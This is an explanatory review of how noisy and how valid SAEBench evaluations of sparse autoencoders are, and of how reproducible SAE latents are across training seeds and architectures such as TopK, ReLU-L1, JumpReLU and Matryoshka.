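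## How much of a score difference is noise

If a Matryoshka SAE scores 0.02 higher than a BatchTopK SAE, the difference may be noise rather than an effect of the architecture. Scores vary with random choices in the test, with the training seed, and from one checkpoint (a copy of the SAE saved during training) to the next. Chanin measured all three kinds of noise in an audit of SAEBench, though only one architecture had multiple training seeds.

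The audit covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 data sets instead of five and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation. The audit does not cover absorption or unlearning.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each test with five evaluation seeds on one JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For SCR and TPP, the table lists the number of latents that the test removes.

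| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
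| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when someone scores two SAEs once each. If a test's noise has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², and 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But nobody knows σ exactly. The audit has only an estimate, s, from five scores, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78:

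|Δ|* = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP at 50 latents, the noise threshold is almost as large as the score itself, so a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high for a single comparison to show an improvement beyond noise.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. With S evaluations per SAE, Chanin's formula is t · s · √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is therefore 2.27s for three evaluations and 1.46s for five. The paper gives about 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its formula and would count too many chance differences as real.

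Zhu and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU on the same layer of the same model, and the scores differed by 0.01 or 0.02 on all six tests. The gaps of 0.02 on SCR and 0.01 on TPP are within the noise if those tests removed at least ten latents. The gap of 0.02 on sparse probing is within the noise if the classifier used one latent. Only the RAVEL gap, 0.71 against 0.70, exceeds its noise threshold.

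These thresholds are rules of thumb, since the noise depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more public SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama-3.1-8B, and says the noise varies between them by up to about a factor of two, but the paper's tables show larger differences for some tests. At 50 latents, TPP's standard deviation was 0.025 on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE but 0.003 on the Llama one. The thresholds also apply to one comparison at a time. SAEBench has seven designs, which make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would pass the threshold by chance on average.

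Some of this noise is easy to reduce. With one latent, sae-probes is about nine times less noisy than the original sparse probing, probably in large part because it averages over many more data sets. Automated interpretability scores a random sample of 1,000 latents. Using the same sample each time cut its standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002 on the main SAE but made no difference on the narrower one. RAVEL's noise is low partly because its score averages two parts, one for changing one fact and one for preserving the others, and one part rose when the other fell. Each part had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average barely changed.

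Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to be deterministic, so the same SAE always gets the same score. This makes results reproducible, but a fixed seed repeats the same random draw, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary with other seeds.

### Variant, training seed and checkpoint

Total noise is at least as large as evaluation noise, because retraining also changes the SAE itself. The scores of Korznikov and colleagues' three BatchTopK SAEs, which differed in training seed, had a standard deviation of 0.026 on sparse probing and 0.049 on RAVEL. The first is about three times Chanin's figure for evaluation noise on one-latent sparse probing, and the second is dozens of times Chanin's figure for RAVEL.

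To separate the sources of variation, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with 32,768 latents and k = 100. Training samples new prefix lengths at random at every step, and the variants differ only in whether it samples one, two, three or four. Chanin trained each variant on 300 million tokens with three different seeds. Scoring every run at nine checkpoints after an initial warm-up gave 108 scores per metric.

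If x is the score of variant v with seed s at checkpoint t, the three parts of the variance are

V_variant = Var_v ( mean_{s,t} x )

V_seed = mean_v ( Var_s ( mean_t x ) )

V_checkpoint = mean_{v,s} ( Var_t x )

V_variant is the spread among the four variants' averages. V_seed is the spread among runs of the same variant, after averaging each run over its checkpoints. V_checkpoint is the variation between checkpoints within a single run. Dividing each by the sum of all three gives its variance share, shown here in per cent. The last column is the average rank correlation between two seeds' rankings of the four variants, where 1 means identical rankings.

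| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39 | 0 | 61 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27 | 8 | 65 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL | 25 | 26 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Automated interpretability | 16 | 11 | 72 | 0.67 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15 | 68 | 17 | −0.33 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9 | 45 | 46 | −0.20 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5 | 15 | 80 | −0.33 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5 | 71 | 24 | −0.33 |

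Only seven of the 34 metrics had a variant share above 20%, a level that pure noise almost never reached in Chanin's simulation. They are explained variance, reconstruction error, the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, the fraction of live latents, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one and with five latents. The first three measure reconstruction in nearly the same way, so these are fewer than seven separate findings.

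The simulation also assumed that the training seed has no effect, which is clearly wrong for some metrics. If seeds matter and variants do not, averages over three seeds will still differ between variants, and V_variant will be about a third of V_seed. A real variant effect should therefore push the variant's share well above a third of the seed's share. For sae-probes with one latent, the variant's share is 27% and the seed's is 8%, a ratio that would arise by chance less than about one time in a hundred. For RAVEL, the shares are 25% and 26%, a ratio that would arise by chance about one time in ten, so its place among the seven is doubtful. RAVEL's ranking of the variants is also hardly consistent across seeds. Automated interpretability missed the 20% mark, but the evidence for a variant effect is slightly stronger there than for RAVEL.

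For sparse probing with one latent, a third of the seed's share is 24%, far above the variant's 5%, so there is no sign of a variant effect. Reconstruction does show one. Seeds contribute almost nothing to differences in explained variance, and much of the checkpoint's share is steady improvement during training. The variants rank in the same order for all three seeds, and the one with the fewest prefixes reconstructs best.

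On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR at ten latents and sparse probing with one, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a different winner depending on the seed. But nine is fewer than chance would produce. If each seed's winner were drawn at random from the four variants, all three would differ 24 times out of 64, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Another nine metrics had the same winner for every seed, compared with about two expected by chance, although several of those nine are closely related measures of reconstruction.

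This experiment compares the effect of one hyperparameter with that of the seed. All four variants are Matryoshka SAEs, so the differences between them are naturally small. A change of architecture could well account for a larger share of the variation in scores.

### BatchTopK against Matryoshka

Chanin's other experiment covers two architectures, with a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at k = 50 and another of each at k = 100. Each of the four SAEs was trained for 1.5 billion tokens. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints of each and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for every metric. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores. The noise is the standard deviation of one SAE's scores around a smooth curve fitted to its training history. A ratio of 1 means the differences among the four SAEs are only as large as one SAE's fluctuations between checkpoints.

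| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, explained variance | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 4.2 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| SCR, 50 latents or more | 1.5 |
| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents | 1.1 to 1.6 |

All four SAEs used the same training seed, so the study does not compare the effect of seeds with the effect of architecture. Chanin acknowledges this and says that replicating the study with several seeds would be useful future work. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training all four with two more seeds would take about 96 GPU-hours.

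The signal also mixes architecture with sparsity, because two of the SAEs have twice as many active latents as the other two. Doubling k improves reconstruction whatever the architecture, so reconstruction error would probably have a high ratio here even if BatchTopK and Matryoshka reconstructed equally well.

For language models, fluctuation between checkpoints can substitute for repeated seeds and takes less compute to measure, but Chanin's Matryoshka experiment gives little support for using it this way with SAEs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten language models with a billion parameters each, using different initial weights and data orders, and found that benchmarks with more fluctuation between late checkpoints also had more seed noise (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). In Chanin's experiment, the seed's share of the variance was three times the checkpoint's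 for sparse probing with one latent, but less than a fifth for TPP at 20 latents.

The signal-to-noise ratios are therefore too high for any metric that depends heavily on the seed. If seed variance were three times checkpoint variance here as well, the total noise in one-latent sparse probing would double, and its ratio would fall from 4.2 to about 2.

Metrics also agree less with each other when the SAEs are more similar. The average rank correlation between informative metrics was 0.44 on the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but only 0.08 on the four Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing with one latent tended to rank those variants in the opposite order from sparse probing with ten. A researcher comparing small modifications could therefore find a metric that favors almost any of them.

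### Checking the tests against known features

A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are firing together. (RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so this check leaves them out.)

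The table gives the rank correlation of each test's scores with two measures of true quality, MCC for the decoder directions and F1 for the latents' accuracy as detectors. Chanin counts a test as valid if its scores correlate with either measure.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
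| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well and can identify a poor SAE, but it can't separate two good ones because both score near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

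The evidence for TPP is the weakest. At ten latents it is unrelated to MCC, and SAEs with better detectors tend to score lower. Its scores follow MCC more closely (0.42) on features too rare for these SAEs to learn, a control that should have shown no relationship. On the real language model, TPP at 50 or more latents also fell as training continued for all four SAEs in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka experiment.

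When ten latents are removed, SCR follows true quality fairly well, but a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably because a perfect dictionary represents an artificial attribute with only one or two latents, so most of the ten removed have nothing to do with the attribute. If so, removing many latents does more damage to better dictionaries, which would also explain the reversal at 500 latents. Real attributes such as gender may involve more latents, so the problem could be smaller on language models.

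Chanin also emphasizes SCR's instability when the artificial data change. Among trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90 on one modified data set and −0.10 on another. But each correlation comes from only five SAEs, and rank correlations among five items vary widely by chance.

On the real model, SCR at ten latents fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin treats this as a clear sign of a bad metric, since training should improve an SAE. But absorption lowers the training loss, so longer training could make a BatchTopK SAE separate concepts less cleanly, and a good measure of separation should then fall. This argument doesn't apply to TPP at 50 latents or more, which declined for Matryoshka too.

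Chanin recommends dropping both tests, and their results at the usual settings justify that as practical advice. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B on RAVEL and the larger probing suite. (Chanin is one of the authors.)

Without SCR and TPP, however, RAVEL is the only audited test that can detect wrong decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its detector but got another latent's direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed within 0.001 of their original values, because those tests don't use the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, SCR from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004.

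### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

SAEBench put Matryoshka first on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. The audit affects each of these results differently.

The absorption result is the least likely to be noise, even though the audit did not test that metric. Bussmann and colleagues found a gap of 0.44 between BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Evaluation noise could explain that gap only if the metric had a standard deviation of about 0.11, nearly twice the largest that Chanin found for any test on any of the four SAEs. Nobody has published how much the metric varies across training seeds, but Matryoshka SAEs trained separately at each sparsity level also absorbed much less than the alternatives.

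RAVEL has so little evaluation noise that almost any visible lead exceeds it. But the training seed accounted for as much of the variance as the variant did in the Matryoshka experiment, and SAEBench trained each configuration only once, so Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL is plausible but unproven.

The reported 30 to 40% margin on SCR is too large to be evaluation noise. SAEBench removes 20 latents in its main results, and Chanin's SAE scored 0.263 at that setting, with a noise threshold of about 0.03. A 30% margin on that score would be about 0.08. Twenty latents is also within the range where SCR still followed true quality on artificial data. The lead is probably a real difference between the SAEs, but SCR's other failures make it unclear how much of it reflects better features.

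At 20 latents, a TPP difference must exceed about 0.06 to be distinguished from noise, and the score was only 0.045. Matryoshka would need to score more than twice as high as an SAE with that score for a single comparison to meet this threshold, and even then the test's validity would be in doubt. The sparse probing lead cannot be distinguished from noise either, because all the designs scored close together and the seed has the largest effect on that metric.

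Shi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in their survey. They recommend keeping the individual measurements with their uncertainty and not treating the benchmark's ranking as uniformly validated.

The evidence that Matryoshka reconstructs worse than BatchTopK is stronger than the evidence for most of its advantages. The gap in explained variance is small, at 0.02, but the standard deviation across seeds in Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK runs was only 0.001.

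### How many runs a comparison needs

The usual way to plan a comparison is a power calculation, which finds the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. Let s be the standard deviation of scores across training seeds and δ the smallest difference between two designs that would matter. The number of runs per design is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/δ² ≈ 15.7 s²/δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

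| True difference between designs | Runs per design |
|---|---|
| Half of s | 63 |
| Equal to s | 16 |
| Twice s | 4 |
| Three times s | 2 |

The formula treats s as known. When researchers estimate s from the same runs, they need one or two more runs per design. With only three seeds per design, two designs must differ by about 3.1s for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

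*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide for reinforcement learning, compares two versions of an algorithm that averaged 3,690 and 5,323 points over ten runs each, with standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454. The difference was significant with ten seeds but not with five. The formula gives 9.7 runs for these figures.

The number of runs needed to detect a difference between SAE designs depends heavily on the metric. Korznikov and colleagues' seed deviations for BatchTopK give only a rough sense of scale, because they come from three runs. On explained variance, a difference of 0.02 is 20 times the seed deviation, so a couple of runs per design would be enough. On sparse probing, where the seed deviation was 0.026, detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 27 runs per design. On RAVEL, where it was 0.049, detecting a difference of 0.01 requires 377. Zhu and colleagues reported gaps of these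 sizes between TopK and JumpReLU.

Scoring the same SAEs repeatedly doesn't get around this. If each run is scored m times, the variance of its average score is

σ_training² + σ_evaluation²/m

For sparse probing, Chanin's evaluation noise of 0.009 contributes little to the s of 0.026. Even averaging over unlimited evaluations would only reduce s to about 0.024.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation, then calculating how many more are needed. Its calculation uses paired runs, which for SAEs would mean training both designs with the same seed and data and analyzing the difference within each pair. Pairing helps only if seeds that score well with one design tend to score well with the other, which SAE studies have not established.

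Running several seeds helps only if researchers report all the results. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on artificial data with ten seeds per setting, and found that the seed could substantially change how well they learned concepts, though the overall trends held. Its main figures show the best seed because its proofs concern what an SAE can represent. Showing only the best seed would be misleading in a comparison of designs. The best of ten runs lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a design with ten attempts has an advantage over an equally good design with three.

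The 27 runs per design for sparse probing take a lot of compute but are feasible. Chanin's SAEs took about three GPU-hours each to train on 300 million tokens, so two designs would need about 160 GPU-hours of training. The audit used 500 to 650 GPU-hours just to score its checkpoints.

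## Which features come back when the seed changes

Retraining an SAE from new initial weights barely changes its explained variance, but it changes the latents far more. How much they change depends partly on the architecture.

### Shared latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens for both but different initial weights. Under the strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder to match, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

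The similarities fall into two clusters. Some latents have a close counterpart in the other SAE, and the rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are paired with nearly unrelated latents. Even after training on Pythia-160M with seven more seeds, for nine SAEs in total, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), rather than 35%. So latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share found in only one SAE falls slowly as seeds are added, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some latents would probably still be unique to one SAE however many were trained.

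Many orphans look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. Latents shared across more seeds scored higher on average, but some orphans also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

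Paulo and Belrose also compared architectures on GPT-2. ReLU-L1 and Gated SAEs, which both train with an L1 penalty, shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. The difference between ReLU-L1 and TopK remained when they controlled for sparsity.

### Why earlier reports exceeded 90%

According to Paulo and Belrose, two papers from 2024 found much more overlap, with GPT-2 SAEs trained from different seeds sharing more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose point to two differences: the earlier SAEs were smaller, and they used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

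SAE size probably doesn't explain the result in one of the two papers, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Its SAEs started with 46,080 latents, and the one used for the seed comparison still had about 26,000 alive, not much fewer than 32,768. The L1 penalty and the paper's similarity measure are more likely causes. The measure compared each latent with its nearest decoder direction, without checking the encoder.

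The choice of rule can greatly change the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied both kinds of rule to the same dictionaries. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. The gap is unlikely to be that large for every SAE, but it shows why figures of 90% under one rule and 42% under another may conflict less than they seem to.

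### Ninety-six seeds and five designs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, which allows a finer measure than comparing a single pair. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for it, and the average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (at least 0.95), 10% were unstable (at most 0.05), and the remaining 38% came back in some runs but not in others.

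A control experiment supports the idea that stable latents reflect something the base model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automated descriptions of the untrained model's latents could still score well, so interpretability scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

They then compared designs at the same layer and width. HierarchicalTopK, which is not one of the six main architectures, trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k at once.

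| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable share | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU-L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.003 |
| ReLU-L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.006 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 0.619 | 0.053 |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 0.560 | 0.080 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 0.522 | 0.098 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 0.499 | 0.118 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 0.523 | 0.097 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 0.624 | 0.049 |
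| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 0.620 | 0.034 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 0.602 | 0.038 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 0.716 | 0.028 |

At an L0 near 60, the stable share is 29 percentage points higher for ReLU-L1 than for TopK. Raising k from 32 to 80 within TopK lowers the stable share by 12 points. In this experiment, then, switching between ReLU-L1 and TopK affects reproducibility more than twice as much as varying sparsity over this range. Switching between TopK and BatchTopK has no visible effect, as expected, since they have the same loss and closely related activation rules.

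JumpReLU's advantage over TopK depends on L0. Near an L0 of 30, the two designs have almost the same stable share, 0.624 and 0.619. As more latents fire, TopK becomes less reproducible while JumpReLU hardly changes, so JumpReLU leads by about 10 percentage points near an L0 of 60.

Part of ReLU-L1's advantage comes from reconstructing less. At an L0 near 60, it explains 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK, and the extra detail TopK captures may be the part that varies between seeds. In a rough comparison from the table, ReLU-L1 at an L0 of 91 and TopK at an L0 of 32 explain nearly the same variance (85.6% and 86.2%), and their stable shares are 76.4% and 61.9%, so about half of the original gap in stable share remains. JumpReLU also keeps its 10-point lead over TopK when both explain 90.2% of the variance.

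Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a penalty reduces the number of solutions of nearly equal quality. For example, an SAE can rebuild a vector of length 1 with one latent pointing the same way, at strength 1, or with two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side, each at strength 1. The L1 penalty is twice as large for the pair. Under TopK, the two solutions are equally good as long as there is a slot to spare. A higher k leaves more spare slots, which fits the decline from k = 32 to k = 80.

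The smaller gaps in the table may not be reliable, because the paper doesn't report how many seeds it used for the designs other than TopK. It also gives a second figure for TopK at the same layer and width, 0.447 instead of 0.522, without stating k. That difference of 7.5 points is much smaller than a gap of 29 points, but not much smaller than a gap of 10.

The layer and base model matter about as much as the architecture. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share of stable latents ranges from 0.34 at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 0.68 at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

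### A study with the opposite order

In *Position*, which argues for making consistency a standard measure, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that TopK was the most reproducible design and ReLU-L1 the least. They trained seven designs with several seeds, again changing only the initial weights. To score reproducibility, they paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarity across the pairs, so identical dictionaries score 1.

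| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Annealing | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU-L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead latents probably account for much of the conflict. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Ablating Archetypes* that this possibility was raised in the public review of Paulo and Belrose's paper. A latent that dies early stays near its random starting direction, so its best match in another SAE will have a similarity of perhaps 0.1. Song and colleagues average over all latents, including dead ones, and they found more dead ones in ReLU-L1 and JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK and Gated SAEs. If the live latents of the ReLU-L1 SAE on Pythia-160M agreed as well as TopK's latents did, about half of its latents would have to be dead to lower the average to 0.47.

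Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, and only 0.3% of their ReLU-L1 latents were unstable. A dead latent would nearly always count as unstable, so their SAEs must have had very few. Live latents may therefore be about equally stable in the two studies, with the different results coming from how many latents each training recipe left dead.

Song and colleagues also do not hold L0 equal across designs. They report each design at the setting that gave the highest consistency. On Pythia-160M, ReLU-L1 did best with the strongest of the six penalties they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. TopK likewise did best with the smallest k they tried, 20. The Gemma results come from two seeds, so each setting has a single pair of SAEs to compare.

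An L1 penalty does not guarantee reproducible latents, even where dead latents are not the main concern. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* trained ReLU-L1 SAEs on two image models. The share of sampled latents whose match exceeded 0.7 in both encoder and decoder was 20% in an SAE with an L0 of 552, 52% at an L0 of 223 and 79% at an L0 of 76. The layer, the model or the width also changed between these settings, so sparsity may not fully explain the differences.

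Matryoshka's consistency in the table is 0.14 to 0.16 lower than BatchTopK's on both base models, although Matryoshka came first on most of SAEBench's metrics. In the table by Gerasimov and colleagues, the most reproducible design is ReLU-L1, which came last on most of the same metrics. The most reproducible architecture is therefore not necessarily the one with the best SAEBench scores.

### What the unstable latents do

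Explained variance can stay constant while latents change because the changing latents contribute little to it. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened the base model's next-token predictions far more than removing the unstable ones.

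The two groups also respond to different things. Automated descriptions of unstable latents tend to concern spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor". Stable latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to" and its variants. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given 100 labeled descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 others as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

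Song and colleagues found the same link with frequency. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average similarity of matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. This may be because rarely firing latents have little effect on the training loss, so the data only weakly constrain their direction. However, frequency does not explain everything, since Paulo and Belrose found a considerable number of orphans that fired more often than latents present in all nine SAEs.

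Individual unstable latents change from one SAE to another, but together they cover much the same region, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found the smaller subspace in which one SAE's unstable decoder directions mostly lie. This subspace fitted the unstable directions of the other SAEs nearly as well as their own subspaces did.

For example, suppose three latents have directions that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any vector in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with positive strengths. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives new latents that can also rebuild every vector in the plane, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest old latent. The two sets therefore share no latents under the 0.7 rule.

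Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial version of this with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features at equal strength. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, but the SAEs still recovered the plane.

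The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable directions have an effective rank of about 500 (0.65 of the model's 768 dimensions), compared with about 620 for the same number of stable directions. A 500-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 65% of a random direction's squared length, so the subspaces from two seeds would overlap considerably even if they shared little structure. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the artificial model shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable latent arises that way.

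A match in direction can also overstate how much two SAEs have in common. *Carrying Feature Ablations* removed a latent from the image model, then separately removed its match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 still failed.

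### Overlap between different architectures

The most direct test of whether architecture changes the features would be to train several SAEs of each of two architectures, such as TopK and JumpReLU, at the same width and L0, then compare the feature overlap between architectures with the overlap between seeds of the same architecture. If the overlaps were equal, changing the architecture would affect the dictionary's contents no more than changing the seed. No one appears to have published this comparison.

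The closest experiment is in *Identifying Functionally Important Features*, which changed the loss but kept the activation rule. All its SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty. The standard version was trained to reconstruct the activations of its own layer. An end-to-end version was trained instead to preserve the base model's final predictions, and a mixed version was trained to preserve those predictions and also reconstruct the activations of later layers.

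Two end-to-end SAEs with different seeds learned quite different directions, while two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones, as did two mixed SAEs. Changing the loss was therefore enough to change how much the seed mattered. The similarities between ordinary and mixed SAEs formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of very different directions. Both types learned similar directions when retrained with a new seed, so the seed cannot easily explain the second cluster, and the loss must have changed some of the features.

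This experiment matched the SAEs on how well they preserved predictions but not on sparsity. The ordinary SAE had an L0 of 69 and 26,000 live latents, while the mixed one had an L0 of 37 and 15,000 live latents. Those differences could account for some of the mismatch. The change of loss is also more drastic than any difference between TopK and JumpReLU.

The stable shares in the table by Gerasimov and colleagues give some indirect evidence about the main designs. At an L0 near 60, a ReLU-L1 SAE has about 13,300 stable latents and a TopK SAE about 8,600. A counterpart that appears in nearly all TopK runs is itself a stable TopK latent, so at most about 8,600 of the stable ReLU-L1 latents can have one. TopK SAEs must therefore fail to find at least 4,700 of the stable ReLU-L1 latents reliably, which is more than a third.

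The same calculation gives a minimum of 19% when k rises from 32 to 80 within TopK, and 16% between JumpReLU and TopK at an L0 near 60. Between BatchTopK and TopK the minimum is essentially zero, so the true difference is unknown. These figures are rough because they assume that each latent has one counterpart and that two directions matching a third also match each other, which a threshold of 0.7 does not guarantee. They still suggest that moving from ReLU-L1 to TopK changes the dictionary's contents more than a new seed would.

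*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B by measuring how similar the decoder directions within each dictionary are to one another. The two designs behaved alike at low L0. At high L0, the directions in BatchTopK dictionaries became more similar to one another than those in JumpReLU dictionaries, and BatchTopK did worse on sparse probing. Reproducibility followed a similar pattern, with JumpReLU and TopK similar at low L0 and diverging as it rose. But two dictionaries can have the same internal geometry and contain different latents, so we can infer little about overlap from this result.

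The missing comparison between architectures would not need much new training. Song and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M using the same data and the same six values of k, with three seeds each. If those dictionaries still exist, someone only has to match them across the two architectures.

### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

In archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, a clustering algorithm first picks out typical activation vectors, and each decoder direction must then stay close to a weighted average of them. Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run started from the same cluster centers, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

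They tested this by giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared start. The distances in the table are average cosine distances between matched latents, so 0 means identical dictionaries.

| Version | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

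The shared start alone produced more agreement than the archetypal restriction, and much better reconstruction. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starts, the restriction slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest latent in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The tests covered only one layer of a small language model and one class of images, and didn't search over settings, so the restriction might still help elsewhere. But agreement between runs with the same start is poor evidence that the data determine the features.

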